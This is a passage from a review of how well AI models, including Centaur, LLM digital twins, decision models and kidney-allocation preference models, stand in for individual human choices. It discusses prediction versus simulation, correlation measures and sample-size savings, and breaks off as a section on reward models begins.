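Binz and colleagues take this as evidence that people combine two rules of thumb instead of weighing up all the ratings, but the choices can't show that. In their formula, trust in the better experts gives the four ratings weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and counting gives each a weight of 1. A blend with 90% trust is therefore still a way of weighing up all the ratings, with weights of 1, 0.55, 0.33 and 0.21. It differs from the strategy they reject, which has weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, only in how steeply the weights fall. Centaur helped to find a better formula, but people with different thought processes could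 all make choices that fit it.

### Predicting the next choice and simulating a whole session

All the scores so far measure next-choice prediction, in which the model predicts each choice from what the person did up to that point. In a free simulation, the model makes every choice itself, based on its own earlier choices and their results. Namazova and colleagues show that a model can do well at next-choice prediction and badly at free simulation.

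They illustrate this with a model that repeats the last choice. Suppose a manager places 100 orders with two suppliers. Supplier A delivers on time 80% of the time and B 20%, but after 50 orders the two rates swap. The manager orders from A 55 times, notices the change, and orders from B for the remaining 45. The repetition model assigns a probability of 0.99 to whichever supplier the manager used last. After the first order, it predicts 98 of the remaining 99 choices correctly, with an average log loss of 0.056. It misses only the first order from B, then predicts B for the rest because that was the manager's last choice.

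When the model places the orders itself, starting with A, it switches suppliers at random about once in 100 orders, regardless of how the deliveries turn out. Across many simulations, 69% are using A at order 50 and 57% at order 100, with no visible change when A becomes unreliable. Real managers who behave like the one in the record would all have moved to B. The model looked responsive in the prediction test only because the record already contained the manager's reactions.

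A model that learns from deliveries could score worse in the prediction test and still simulate the manager better. With expected on-time rates of 0.8 and 0.2 and a sensitivity of 2.5, the softmax rule gives the preferred supplier a 0.82 probability of being chosen. The log loss for each choice of that supplier is 0.20, more than three times the repetition model's average. But the learning model's simulated orders would move to B once A's deliveries got worse.

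Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur in both ways on three tasks. The first was a slot machine game with a swap like the one above. Centaur predicted single choices better than Llama, but in free simulation its choices shifted only weakly after the swap. In some runs it stayed with the same machine to the end, and in others it switched back and forth seemingly at random. Llama's simulations were closer to the expected pattern. Because the "participants" in this task were simulated learners, the result shows a mismatch with a standard theory of learning, not directly with people.

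The second task used data from 31 people playing the game with one or six free choices, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur predicted these people's choices about as well as a standard learning model. But in free simulation, unlike people, it didn't explore more in long games than in short ones, or gradually shift towards the better machine.

In the third, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number and have to notice when the rule changes. Psych-101 doesn't include this test. A four-parameter cognitive model beat Centaur at both prediction and simulation. Centaur also made many more errors than people did, such as sticking to a rule after feedback that it was wrong.

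Binz and colleagues, who developed Centaur, had run their own simulations, with better results. In the game with short and long rounds, they found that Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8, which was statistically equivalent within a margin of three points. In the spaceship task, Centaur's simulated sessions showed the same mixture of learning styles as people's. They also report that Centaur explored uncertain options about as much as people do.

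The similar earnings are compatible with Namazova's result, because average earnings don't show how choices change during a session. Someone who picks the better machine 60% of the time at first and 80% at the end can earn as much as someone who picks it 70% of the time throughout. The similar level of exploration is harder to reconcile with the lack of a difference between short and long games. The two groups summarised their simulations with different statistics, so finding out who is right would require computing both sets of statistics on the same simulated sessions.

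A purchasing assistant can shift from prediction to free simulation without anyone noticing. While the manager places most of the orders, the assistant predicts each choice from the manager's own record. If the manager then leaves for two months and the assistant logs its own orders as the manager's, it begins to copy its own earlier choices. It may keep ordering from a supplier that the manager would have dropped after the third late delivery, and each new order makes the next one look more certain. The log should therefore mark which orders the manager made. Before the assistant works alone for long, its developers should also test it on simulated months in which a good supplier becomes unreliable.

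## Comparing models of individuals with the individuals themselves

The strictest test of a proxy for one person is to ask the person and the proxy the same new question and compare their answers. Most tests in the last two sections were easier because they scored predictions of population choice rates, or of a person's next choice given the earlier part of the session. With a new question, the model has no sequence to continue and must predict the answer from other information about the person.

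The comparison needs two reference points. One is the score of a model with no information about the person, which can be high because many questions have an answer that most people give. The other is people's test–retest consistency.

### How researchers build a digital twin

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published *Twin-2K-500*, a large dataset for building digital twins, which are language models that answer as one particular person. Over four sessions totaling about two and a half hours, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions. Of these, 279 measured personality, 85 tested reasoning and knowledge, 34 measured economic preferences such as risk aversion, and 14 asked for demographic details. Another 48 came from classic experiments on biases, and 40 asked whether the person would buy a given product at a given price.

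Building a basic twin requires no training. A program converts the person's record into one long text with every question, its options and the person's answer. The prompt instructs the model to answer as this person and adds the new question. The model's weights are the same for everyone, so everything specific to the person comes from the text.

Toubia and colleagues left the 88 questions on biases and prices out of the text and had the twins answer them. In the last session, the participants answered these questions a second time. For each question, the accuracy is

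$$1 - \frac{|\text{twin's answer} - \text{person's answer}|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

On a scale from 1 to 7, an answer that is one point off has an accuracy of 0.83. On a yes/no question, the accuracy is either 1 or 0.

### Two encouraging studies

The twins' accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for the participants' own second answers. Toubia and colleagues put the twins at about 88% of people's consistency with themselves. However, random answers had an accuracy of 59.2%, or 72% of the same benchmark. On the completeness measure from the gamble studies, the twins covered 56% of the distance from random answers to the participants' second answers. Twins built in a dozen other ways, including with different models and summaries of the record, had accuracies between 67.9% and 71.9%.

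The twins also reproduced only about half of the known experimental effects. In one question, a vaccine with a 5% risk of death protects against a flu with a 10% risk of death. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of twins did.

The other study used interviews. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and repeated it two weeks later. The first version of the study reported that the twins reproduced survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants did. The researchers have since repeated the analysis with a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5. Accuracy here is the share of exact matches:

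| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Relative to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own retest | 79.5% | 100% |

The figure of 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting the most common answer reaches 75% of the retest accuracy. But using the interview and survey answers closed two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the retest, while using demographics closed almost none of it. Some of this improvement came from retrieval, since the interviews directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, even after the researchers had removed survey questions that closely resembled interview questions.

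Surveys and a two-hour interview did not, however, improve the twins' predictions of choices with money at stake. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with interviews and surveys missed the person's choice by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for the twins with only demographics and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants' own second choices differed from their first by 0.21, so there was room for improvement.

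### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested the Twin-2K-500 twins much more broadly in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The team of 23 included four of the dataset's six creators. They invited the original participants to 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, political news, hiring algorithms and luxury goods, and 1,784 took part in at least one. The team preregistered all 164 outcomes. They gave each twin the person's full record and the same version of the questions that the person received.

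| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A language model given no information about the person achieved 88% of the full twin's improvement over random answers. Predictions based on the full record of 500 answers were no more accurate than predictions based on 14 demographic facts, as chance could easily explain the difference of 0.002.

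The correlation measures whether the people who gave higher answers to a question also had twins that gave higher answers. The full record helped more here, but a correlation of 0.20 is still low. Its square is 0.04, so a straight-line prediction from the twins' answers would explain about 4% of the variation in people's answers. The model with no personal information scored above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.

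Twins can improve on correlation without improving on accuracy. Suppose two people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographics answer 3 for both, and twins given the full record answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but only the twins with the full record put the two people in the right order. In one of the 19 studies, the full record raised the correlation on this question from 0.11 to 0.56 but the accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91.

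Building the twins in other ways changed the correlation little. Peng and colleagues tried newer models, shorter summaries of the record, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the dataset, and Centaur. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from the original model with its randomness switched off.

### Correlation within a person and across people

The 2024 version of the interview study reported much higher correlations. Peng and colleagues point out that it calculated them across questions for each participant, whereas they calculated theirs across participants for each question. The two calculations can give opposite impressions of the same answers. In this invented example, three managers and their twins rate how important four things are in a supplier, from 1 to 7. Each cell gives the manager's answer, then the twin's:

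| | Clara | David | Elena | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual delivery | 7 / 6 | 6 / 7 | 5 / 6 | 0 |
| Low price | 5 / 6 | 6 / 5 | 7 / 6 | 0 |
| Friendly staff | 4 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 | 0 |
| Attractive packaging | 1 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 0 |
| Correlation across questions | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 | |

The twins' ratings match the managers' well within each column. The twins rate punctuality and price high and packaging low, as the managers do, and no answer is more than one point off. But nearly any manager would give such ratings, so a model can get this pattern right without information about Clara. The differences between the twins' ratings within each row contain no information about which managers care more about that item. Clara's answers are even closer to those of David's twin than to those of her own twin.

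Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found this pattern in real data. They used six language models to build twins from the Twin-2K-500 records and calculated both correlations on the original bias and pricing questions. Correlations within a person were medium to large, but those across people were mostly below 0.30. For about half the tasks, the across-people correlations were no higher than random answers could produce.

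The earlier studies also looked better because of their benchmarks and questions. Dividing a twin's accuracy by retest accuracy gives the twin credit for whatever a model can predict about people in general, and Toubia and colleagues had not tested twins given only demographics. Many of their questions came from famous experiments that are probably described in language models' training data. In the new studies, twins showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stay with the preselected option) in a classic experiment but not in a new version of it.

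### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues group the differences between twins and people under five headings:

- Insufficient individuation: the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were closer to the answers of the model with no personal information than to those of the real person.
- Stereotyping: the full twins' answers were closer still to those of twins with only demographics.
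- Representation bias: twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- Ideological bias: twins were more trusting of other people than their human counterparts were, and also more favourable to technology, for example to hiring by algorithm.
- Hyper-rationality: twins knew too many facts and made too few errors of reasoning.

The low variation is a serious fault in a simulated population but not necessarily in a decision proxy. If a record explains only a small part of someone's answer, the best single prediction is close to the average, for the same reason that partial pooling pulls estimates towards the group. This reasoning doesn't justify errors in a consistent direction, such as too much trust in technology.

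Park and colleagues repeated several of these tests on their own twins. Twins given only demographics matched a generic simulation 75% of the time and the real person 61% of the time. Twins given interviews and surveys matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the real person 73% of the time. The twins also agreed slightly more often with the person than with the demographic prediction. Adding interviews and surveys did not reduce the twins' hyper-rationality in the economic games.

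### Which records help

In the General Social Survey, the correlation across people between these richer twins and the participants was 0.64 on questions with ordered answers, compared with 0.76 for the participants' own retest. This is far above Peng and colleagues' 0.20. The closer match between the records and the questions is a more likely reason than the newer model, since newer models had not helped in Peng and colleagues' tests. An interview and dozens of survey answers about religion and politics help a lot in predicting someone's other views on those subjects, while a personality test helps little in predicting whether they will share a particular news article.

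Peng and colleagues also used a conventional method, gradient-boosted decision trees, to predict answers from the same records. Unlike the twins, the trees were trained on other participants' answers to each new question. Even with 650 such participants, the correlation between predicted and actual answers stayed below 0.29, so the records contained little information about the new questions. The twins did about as well as trees trained on 180 participants, so the language model made reasonable use of the records. Noise in people's choices probably also limited both methods. If a question has a reliability of 0.25, even a perfect prediction of each person's lasting tendency has a correlation of only 0.5 with their answers.

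Zhang and Ma tested more directly whether relevance matters by predicting answers to a personality questionnaire from different parts of the record. The parts that correlated with the measured traits worked nearly as well as the full record, while demographics did much worse. But the twins' answers were not interchangeable with people's. In one of two datasets, more than half of the questions differed significantly between twins and people in how strongly they contributed to their trait, so equal trait scores could come from different patterns of answers.

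Large amounts of loosely related text may not help. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models a person's Facebook posts and had them complete a 60-question personality questionnaire as that person. With the posts, the models weren't consistently more accurate than they were without them, or than values drawn from the general population. More text didn't steadily reduce the error either. For people with very high or very low scores on a trait, the models often predicted scores near the middle, or were accurate at only one end of the scale. These were older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so current ones may do better.

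In Ellis and Huang's experiment, a person's earlier choices between similar gambles improved predictions much more than the full records did in the 19 new studies. The manager's twenty supplier choices are therefore probably more useful to the purchasing assistant than a two-hour interview about the manager's life.

### How many people a twin can replace

Companies and researchers also want to use twins to survey fewer people. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) calculated how many fewer in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, using 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500. Each experiment has two conditions, such as a choice described in terms of gains or in terms of losses.

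If both people and twins take more risks when they read about losses, their answers will correlate across the whole sample, even if the twins contain no information about individuals. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted the average of each condition from the answers of people and twins before correlating them. What remains is the paired correlation, which measures whether a twin predicts that its person will answer above or below others in the same condition. Four of the experiments show how little this has to do with the average effect, given here in standard deviations:

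| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Paired correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |
| Myside bias | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 |
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |

In the framing experiment, the twins reproduced the average effect quite well but were useless for telling people apart. In the experiment on proportion dominance (the tendency to give percentages more weight than absolute numbers), the effect in the twins had the wrong sign, yet they told people apart better than in any other experiment. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028.

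Prediction-powered inference is a method for combining a few human answers with many predictions. Suppose a company wants to know how its managers rate a new ordering system. It asks 100 managers, whose average rating is 4.5, while their twins average 5.1. The twins of 1,000 other managers average 5.2. The twins seem to be 0.6 too high, so the estimate is 5.2 − 0.6 = 4.6. It is slightly above 4.5 because, according to the twins, the 100 managers are a little less enthusiastic than the rest. In general,

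$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda \hat Y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(Y_j-\lambda \hat Y_j\right)$$

where $Y$ is a human answer, $\hat Y$ a twin's answer, $n$ the number of people asked and $N$ the number of additional twins. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much the twins count. It was 1 in the example, and at 0 the estimate is simply the human average.

With a very large number of twins, the first sum has almost no sampling error. The uncertainty then comes from the second sum, whose variance is $\mathrm{Var}(Y-\lambda\hat Y)/n$. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the human answers and $\rho$ their correlation with the twins' answers, the best choice of $\lambda$ lowers this to

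$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)}{n}$$

Without twins, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$ with $n$ people, so twins can remove at most a share $\rho^2$ of it. They can therefore reduce the number of people a study needs by at most the same share. For a difference between two conditions, the paired correlation replaces $\rho$, at least approximately.

The square of the correlation gives the largest share of a study's participants that twins could replace. For the best correlation, 0.260, the square is 0.068. Wang and colleagues report 6.7%, calculated from the unrounded correlation. A study that needs 1,000 people would therefore still need about 933, even with unlimited twins. With the median correlation of 0.028, twins would replace less than one person.

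This is why the twins could not make up for the missing people in a study that had recruited only 900 of its 1,000 participants. Making up a 10% shortfall requires $\rho^2$ to exceed 0.10, or a correlation above 0.316. Wang and colleagues simulated such shortfalls 500 times for each experiment at its actual size, and the twins never made up the difference. In much smaller studies, with 114 of 128 people, the method sometimes appeared feasible, probably because a small sample can overstate the correlation by chance. This happened most often for proportion dominance, in 17.8% of the simulations.

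These results apply to one set of twins, which used the small model GPT-4.1-mini. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a more favourable test on American party politics, where a person's party bears directly on their answers. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation of six models, at 0.222, and the largest saving was still only 6.9%.

### Correcting an average with a few human answers

Human answers can correct the twins' average even when the twins' answers contain no information about individuals. Suppose every twin in the ordering-system example gives a rating of 5. The twins' average is then 5 and the 100 managers' average is 4.5, so the correction is −0.5 and the corrected estimate is 4.5. This is a good estimate of the average, but the company would have had the same estimate, with the same uncertainty, from the managers' answers alone.

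The test on party politics drew on an original survey in which Democrats and Republicans rated each other and guessed how the other party would rate them. Both sides overestimated the other's hostility, by 24 to 38 points depending on the measure. Estimates from Llama 3.1 8B differed from these figures by 75 points on average. Corrections based on 25 human answers reduced the difference to 18 points, and 500 answers reduced it to 7. The model's average correlation with individuals was 0.017, so nearly all the useful information came from the human answers. The corrected estimates were for twins of a different group of people, who had never answered these questions, so Wang and colleagues could compare the estimates only with the original survey.

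Zhang and Ma's corrections to the personality questionnaire had similar limits. Adjusting each question for the twins' average error almost eliminated the difference in average trait scores but hardly changed the correlations across people, because adding the same number to every twin's answer can't change which twins score higher than others.

### Matching a population without matching its members

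Decision models, a recent type of AI model, reproduce the variety of human answers better than language models do. A decision model takes a description of a situation and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without generating text. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten decision models with eight language models on a household spending survey, several economic games and a field experiment with job applicants.

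The four decision models that lead general benchmarks came closer to the distribution of human answers than language models did in all three settings. In the field experiment, applicants to a call centre chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one at various wages. The share of people choosing the flexible job increased gradually as its relative pay rose. The leading decision models reproduced this curve, while language models tended to switch abruptly from one job to the other. Language models were better at giving typical answers in the economic games, partly because they gave those answers too often. The leading decision models were also about ten times faster than the fastest language model.

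These scores measure only how well a model fits the population, and a model can match a choice rate perfectly without distinguishing one person from another. Such a model is enough for a supplier who wants to know how many customers will pay for speed, but an assistant acting for one manager needs to predict that manager's choices.

In the spending survey, the models received a profile of each of 1,000 real households, with details such as age, income and education. But Saxena and colleagues compared only the overall distributions of answers, which would stay the same if someone shuffled the models' answers among the households. The survey recorded how each household answered, so researchers could use the same data to test whether decision models predict individual households any better than digital twins predict individual people.

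## Models of moral judgement in kidney allocation

Digital twins did poorly partly because people's records had little to do with the new questions. In studies of kidney allocation, the two match closely. Each participant repeatedly decides which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, and a model then predicts that participant's other decisions. Prediction is still difficult because people are often unsure of the answer themselves. A wrong prediction could also lead to a patient's death if a hospital relied on it.

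### From comparisons to weights

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two online studies with 60 pairs of patients per session and up to ten sessions in two weeks. The first study described patients by decades of life gained from the transplant, child dependents, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis, and serious crimes committed. The second used years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, and obesity.

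Most pairs were random combinations of these features. Two pairs per session were attention checks that included a patient who would lose years of life from the transplant. Six pairs reappeared in every session, with the patients and features in a different order so that participants were less likely to recognise them.

Like the purchasing proxy, the standard model applies the logistic rule to a weighted sum of the differences between A and B. Researchers fit the weights to one participant's judgements by minimising log loss.

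Suppose the weights are 0.9 per dependent, 0.6 per decade gained, −0.3 per daily drink and −0.8 per crime. Patient A has one dependent, would gain one decade, had two drinks a day and committed no crimes. Patient B has no dependents, would gain three decades, did not drink and committed one crime. The weighted differences between A and B sum to 0.9 − 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.8 = −0.1, so the participant would choose A with probability 0.48. If B had no criminal record, the probability would be 0.29.

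### How often people reverse themselves

In the second study, participants almost always gave the same answer when one patient was clearly the better candidate. On the three pairs that divided participants, they chose the patient they usually preferred only 86–88% of the time. In one of these pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer on any of the six repeated pairs.

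Given how much participants varied, two answers from the same person differ more often than these percentages suggest. For the pair above, they differ about 20% of the time.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the reversals. On that pair, participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. They also had to confirm every choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so accidental clicks explain few of the reversals. Reversals were most common when the two patients' weighted sums were close, as the logistic rule predicts. Boerstler and colleagues point out that, unfortunately, these difficult pairs are also the most informative about where a person's choice switches from one patient to the other.

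To find out how much a single sitting reveals, they fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' choices on all 5.76 million possible pairs. They did the same for an artificial participant who followed a fixed list of priorities without error. The table shows how often the models agreed in the second study:

| Models compared | Weighted sum | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sittings | 82.7% | 79.6% |
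| Different people, all sittings combined | 77.7% | 73.4% |
| Artificial participant, different sittings | 89.3% | 88.6% |

Two weighted sums for the same person predicted different choices in about 17% of pairs. Much of this difference comes from the small number of judgements, since the artificial participant's models also differed in about 11% of pairs. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the artificial participant made no random errors, and a person with constant weights whose answers vary when the choice is close would also produce models that differ more than the artificial participant's.

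A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins et al., 2025), provides better evidence of real change. It analysed the choices of 404 people who completed three to five sessions and reversed themselves 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Models fitted to a person's choices in two different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, whereas constant noise would have lowered agreement equally at any distance. Some participants relied on fewer features as the study went on, perhaps because their priorities had settled or because they were bored. Prediction errors also grew over time for people whose answers and models were unstable.

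When a person's answers change, a model should follow the later ones if the person reconsidered and the earlier ones if the person got tired, but the choices alone don't show which happened. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) recommends sampling each person's answers repeatedly so that the model reflects deeply held views. This reduces the influence of passing moods, but it can blend a view that someone has abandoned with the one that replaced it.

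### Rules that a weighted sum cannot express

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public, who each explained their reasoning on three pairs of patients. Half of them used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One of these three said that whether one child or two lost a parent, "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

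Participants also took shortcuts. They ignored small differences, decided by the single most important feature, or counted the points in each patient's favour. For some, the importance of one feature depended on another. For example, dependents mattered only if the patient was young. Four people changed their minds during the interview. One first said that working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements.

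A threshold is enough to mislead a weighted sum. Suppose that, for one person, having any dependents adds 2 to a patient's value and further dependents add nothing. If all three combinations below are equally common, the best-fitting weighted sum adds about 0.9 per dependent. The table gives the probability of choosing the patient with more dependents when nothing else differs:

| Dependents | Person | Weighted sum |
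|---|---|---|
| 1 against 0 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 2 against 0 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 2 against 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Accuracy doesn't reveal this mistake. The weighted sum always predicts the patient with more dependents, which is right 75% of the time, and no model could do better. The mistake matters when another feature favours the patient with one dependent over the patient with two.

A developer could add a feature for whether a patient has any dependents, but would first have to know about the threshold. The interviews are useful for suggesting such rules, but they are weaker evidence of how people decide, because participants' stated reasons may leave out the factor that decided their choice.

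### A model with two stages

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, learn such rules from the choices themselves. Their model first converts each feature into a score and then combines the scores to compare the patients. They derive it from axioms about $H(x,y)$, the probability of choosing patient $x$ over patient $y$:

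- Complementarity: $H(x,y) = 1 - H(y,x)$, so the order of presentation doesn't matter.
- Weak transitivity: $H(x,z)$ is a continuous function of $H(x,y)$ and $H(y,z)$.
- Codomain span: for any patient $x$ and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a possible patient $y$ for whom $H(x,y)$ has that value.
- Noninteractive compositionality: the effect of changing two features can be computed from the effects of changing each one alone.

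From the first three axioms, they prove that an S-shaped function $\sigma$ exists for which

$$\sigma^{-1}(H(x,z)) = \sigma^{-1}(H(x,y)) + \sigma^{-1}(H(y,z))$$

If $\sigma$ is the logistic function and both probabilities on the right are 0.73, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, so the person chooses $x$ over $z$ with probability 0.88. Now take any patient $r$ as a reference and define the value of $x$ as $h(x) = \sigma^{-1}(H(x,r))$. By complementarity, $\sigma^{-1}(H(r,z))$ is $-h(z)$, so $H(x,z) = \sigma(h(x)-h(z))$. The fourth axiom lets us split this value into a separate score for each feature:

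$$H(x,z) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \left[h_i(x_i) - h_i(z_i)\right]\right)$$

If every $h_i$ is a straight line and $\sigma$ is logistic, the model is the ordinary weighted sum. A threshold can be represented by a step in $h_i$. A fifth axiom relaxes the fourth so that the scores can depend on a context feature. For example, years of life gained could then count for more when a patient has no dependents.

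To fit the model to one person, a program searches for the scores that minimise log loss or a similar measure. Each score may only rise, or only fall, as the feature increases. The program tries each feature as the context and keeps the one that predicts best on a held-out fifth of the training data. A penalty keeps the scores similar across contexts.

This flexibility requires more data. With four features of three values each, as in the first study's dataset, a weighted sum has four parameters. The two-stage model has eight without a context feature and 20 with one, so a sitting of 60 judgements would provide only three per parameter. Cousins and colleagues had much more, with over 300 judgements per person on average from Boerstler's studies. They trained on 70% of each person's judgements and tested on the rest:

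| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model, log loss | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Weighted sum | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Small neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The two-stage model and the weighted sum predicted real people's choices about equally well. The two-stage model was clearly more accurate only on simulated people, whom the researchers had programmed with rules from the interviews. For one real participant, its accuracy was 0.78 and the weighted sum's was 0.76, a difference well within the variation between random splits of the data. But the two-stage model's scores showed that the first dependent counted far more than the second, and that life gained mattered only for patients without dependents.

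### Does copying the process help?

The best argument for copying the process is that it could improve predictions in unfamiliar cases. In the threshold example, the weighted sum would choose a patient with five dependents over a patient with one 97% of the time, although the person would be indifferent. A model with the right rule would avoid this error. However, the two-stage model learns scores only for the values in its data, so someone would still have to recognise the threshold and extend it to five dependents. The published test doesn't cover such cases, because random splits put the same kinds of patients in the training and test data. BEAST-GB did transfer between experiments on gambles, but it drew on a theory with much more research behind it.

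A good fit also can't show that the model has copied people's decision process, since different processes can lead to the same choices. The two-stage model excludes some of the rules that people described. Suppose someone ignores a difference of two years on the waiting list but not one of six. In the model, one and three years must then have the same score, as must three and five, and five and seven, so the model must also ignore the difference between one and seven. A rule that counts the features in each patient's favour causes a similar problem. The simulated person who used this rule was the only one for whom the two-stage model did not beat both the weighted sum and the neural network.

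Cousins and colleagues accept that their axioms describe an ideal way of deciding and that people often depart from it. They say accurate prediction may be enough for recommending products. In kidney allocation there is no correct answer to check a model against, so it helps if the person being modelled can look at the rules and object. Someone who sees that the model gives no credit for a second child can say whether that is what they meant. This seems a better reason to use the two-stage model than its accuracy, but nobody has yet tested whether people understand the fitted rules or recognise them as their own.

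### Indecision and language models

All the models above force a choice, but some people would rather not make one. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) showed two groups of people 15 pairs of patients. One group had to choose one patient from each pair, while the other could also opt to flip a coin and did so in 30% of its answers.

Many people who flipped a coin apparently leaned towards one patient but didn't want to decide. The more popular patients received 83% of the votes from the group that had to choose. In the group that could flip a coin, they received 89% if we leave out the coin flips, and 77% if we split them evenly, assuming a flip meant that the patients seemed equal. The two groups' figures match if people who flipped a coin would have chosen the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced.

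McElfresh and colleagues model several reasons why people choose to flip a coin. The patients may be too similar, both may be very deserving, or each may be better in some respect. In their model of similarity, the coin has a fixed value $\lambda$ in the softmax rule, and each patient's value is their lead over the other. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the probability of a coin flip is 0.45 for equal patients and 0.18 when one leads by 2. Computer scientist Hadi Hosseini suggests in a Penn State news article, *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), that people may also want to avoid responsibility.

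*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025; presented at FAccT in June 2026) compared the choices of nine language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, with those of people in earlier studies. When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people. But they combined features differently. People generally gave age priority over drinking but made exceptions. Many models put drinking first, and the two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of drinking or health. The models' priorities weren't very stable either. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first when each question came in a separate conversation.

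The models hardly ever chose to flip the coin, even when the researchers reworded that option. They also gave nearly the same answer every time. Each model chose the less popular patient in between 0.2% and 6% of its answers, compared with 17% for people. As with the digital twins, this low variation is a more serious fault in a model of the public than in a proxy for one person.

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller language models on 3,960 human judgements. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree's. The trained models did flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

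Twenty of a person's judgements were enough for a small neural network to predict their other 20 with 82% accuracy. Language models given the same 20 judgements in their prompt were right 51–64% of the time, and most did little or no better than they did without them. These were older models, and a newer one did learn from a person's earlier choices in Ellis and Huang's experiment on gambles.

### From hypothetical patients to real ones

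The participants in these studies were members of the public with nothing at stake, and real allocation also depends on medical compatibility, logistics and regulation. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses American records of actual kidney offers rather than hypothetical pairs. The records list the offers made to compatible candidates in order, and whether each ended in a bypass, a refusal or an acceptance. The paper's model predicts whether a candidate among the first 100 places will accept the kidney.

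A record of kidney acceptances doesn't contain a choice between two patients based on their dependents or past crimes. Weights estimated from choices between hypothetical patients therefore can't be expected to predict who will accept a kidney, and an acceptance doesn't show that anyone thought one patient more deserving than another.

Hypothetical judgements are more relevant to how the rules should rank patients. The interviewers asked participants to imagine helping a hospital committee write such rules, but Keswani and colleagues found that many participants still confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. An accuracy of 90% on random pairs is also a poor guide to accuracy on difficult cases, where a person's own answers may differ from one day to the next. Doctors and kidney patients might give different answers or be more consistent. Testing whether stated judgements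 predict real decisions would require both from the same people, and none of these studies collected both.

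## Reward models and the effect of optimising against a proxy

Reward models are the most widely used decision proxies. They are trained on human comparisons to score an AI system's outputs, usually a language model's responses. Like the kidney models, they predict choices, but the kidney models' choices are between patients whom somebody else has described, while an AI system uses a reward model's predictions to decide what to produce.

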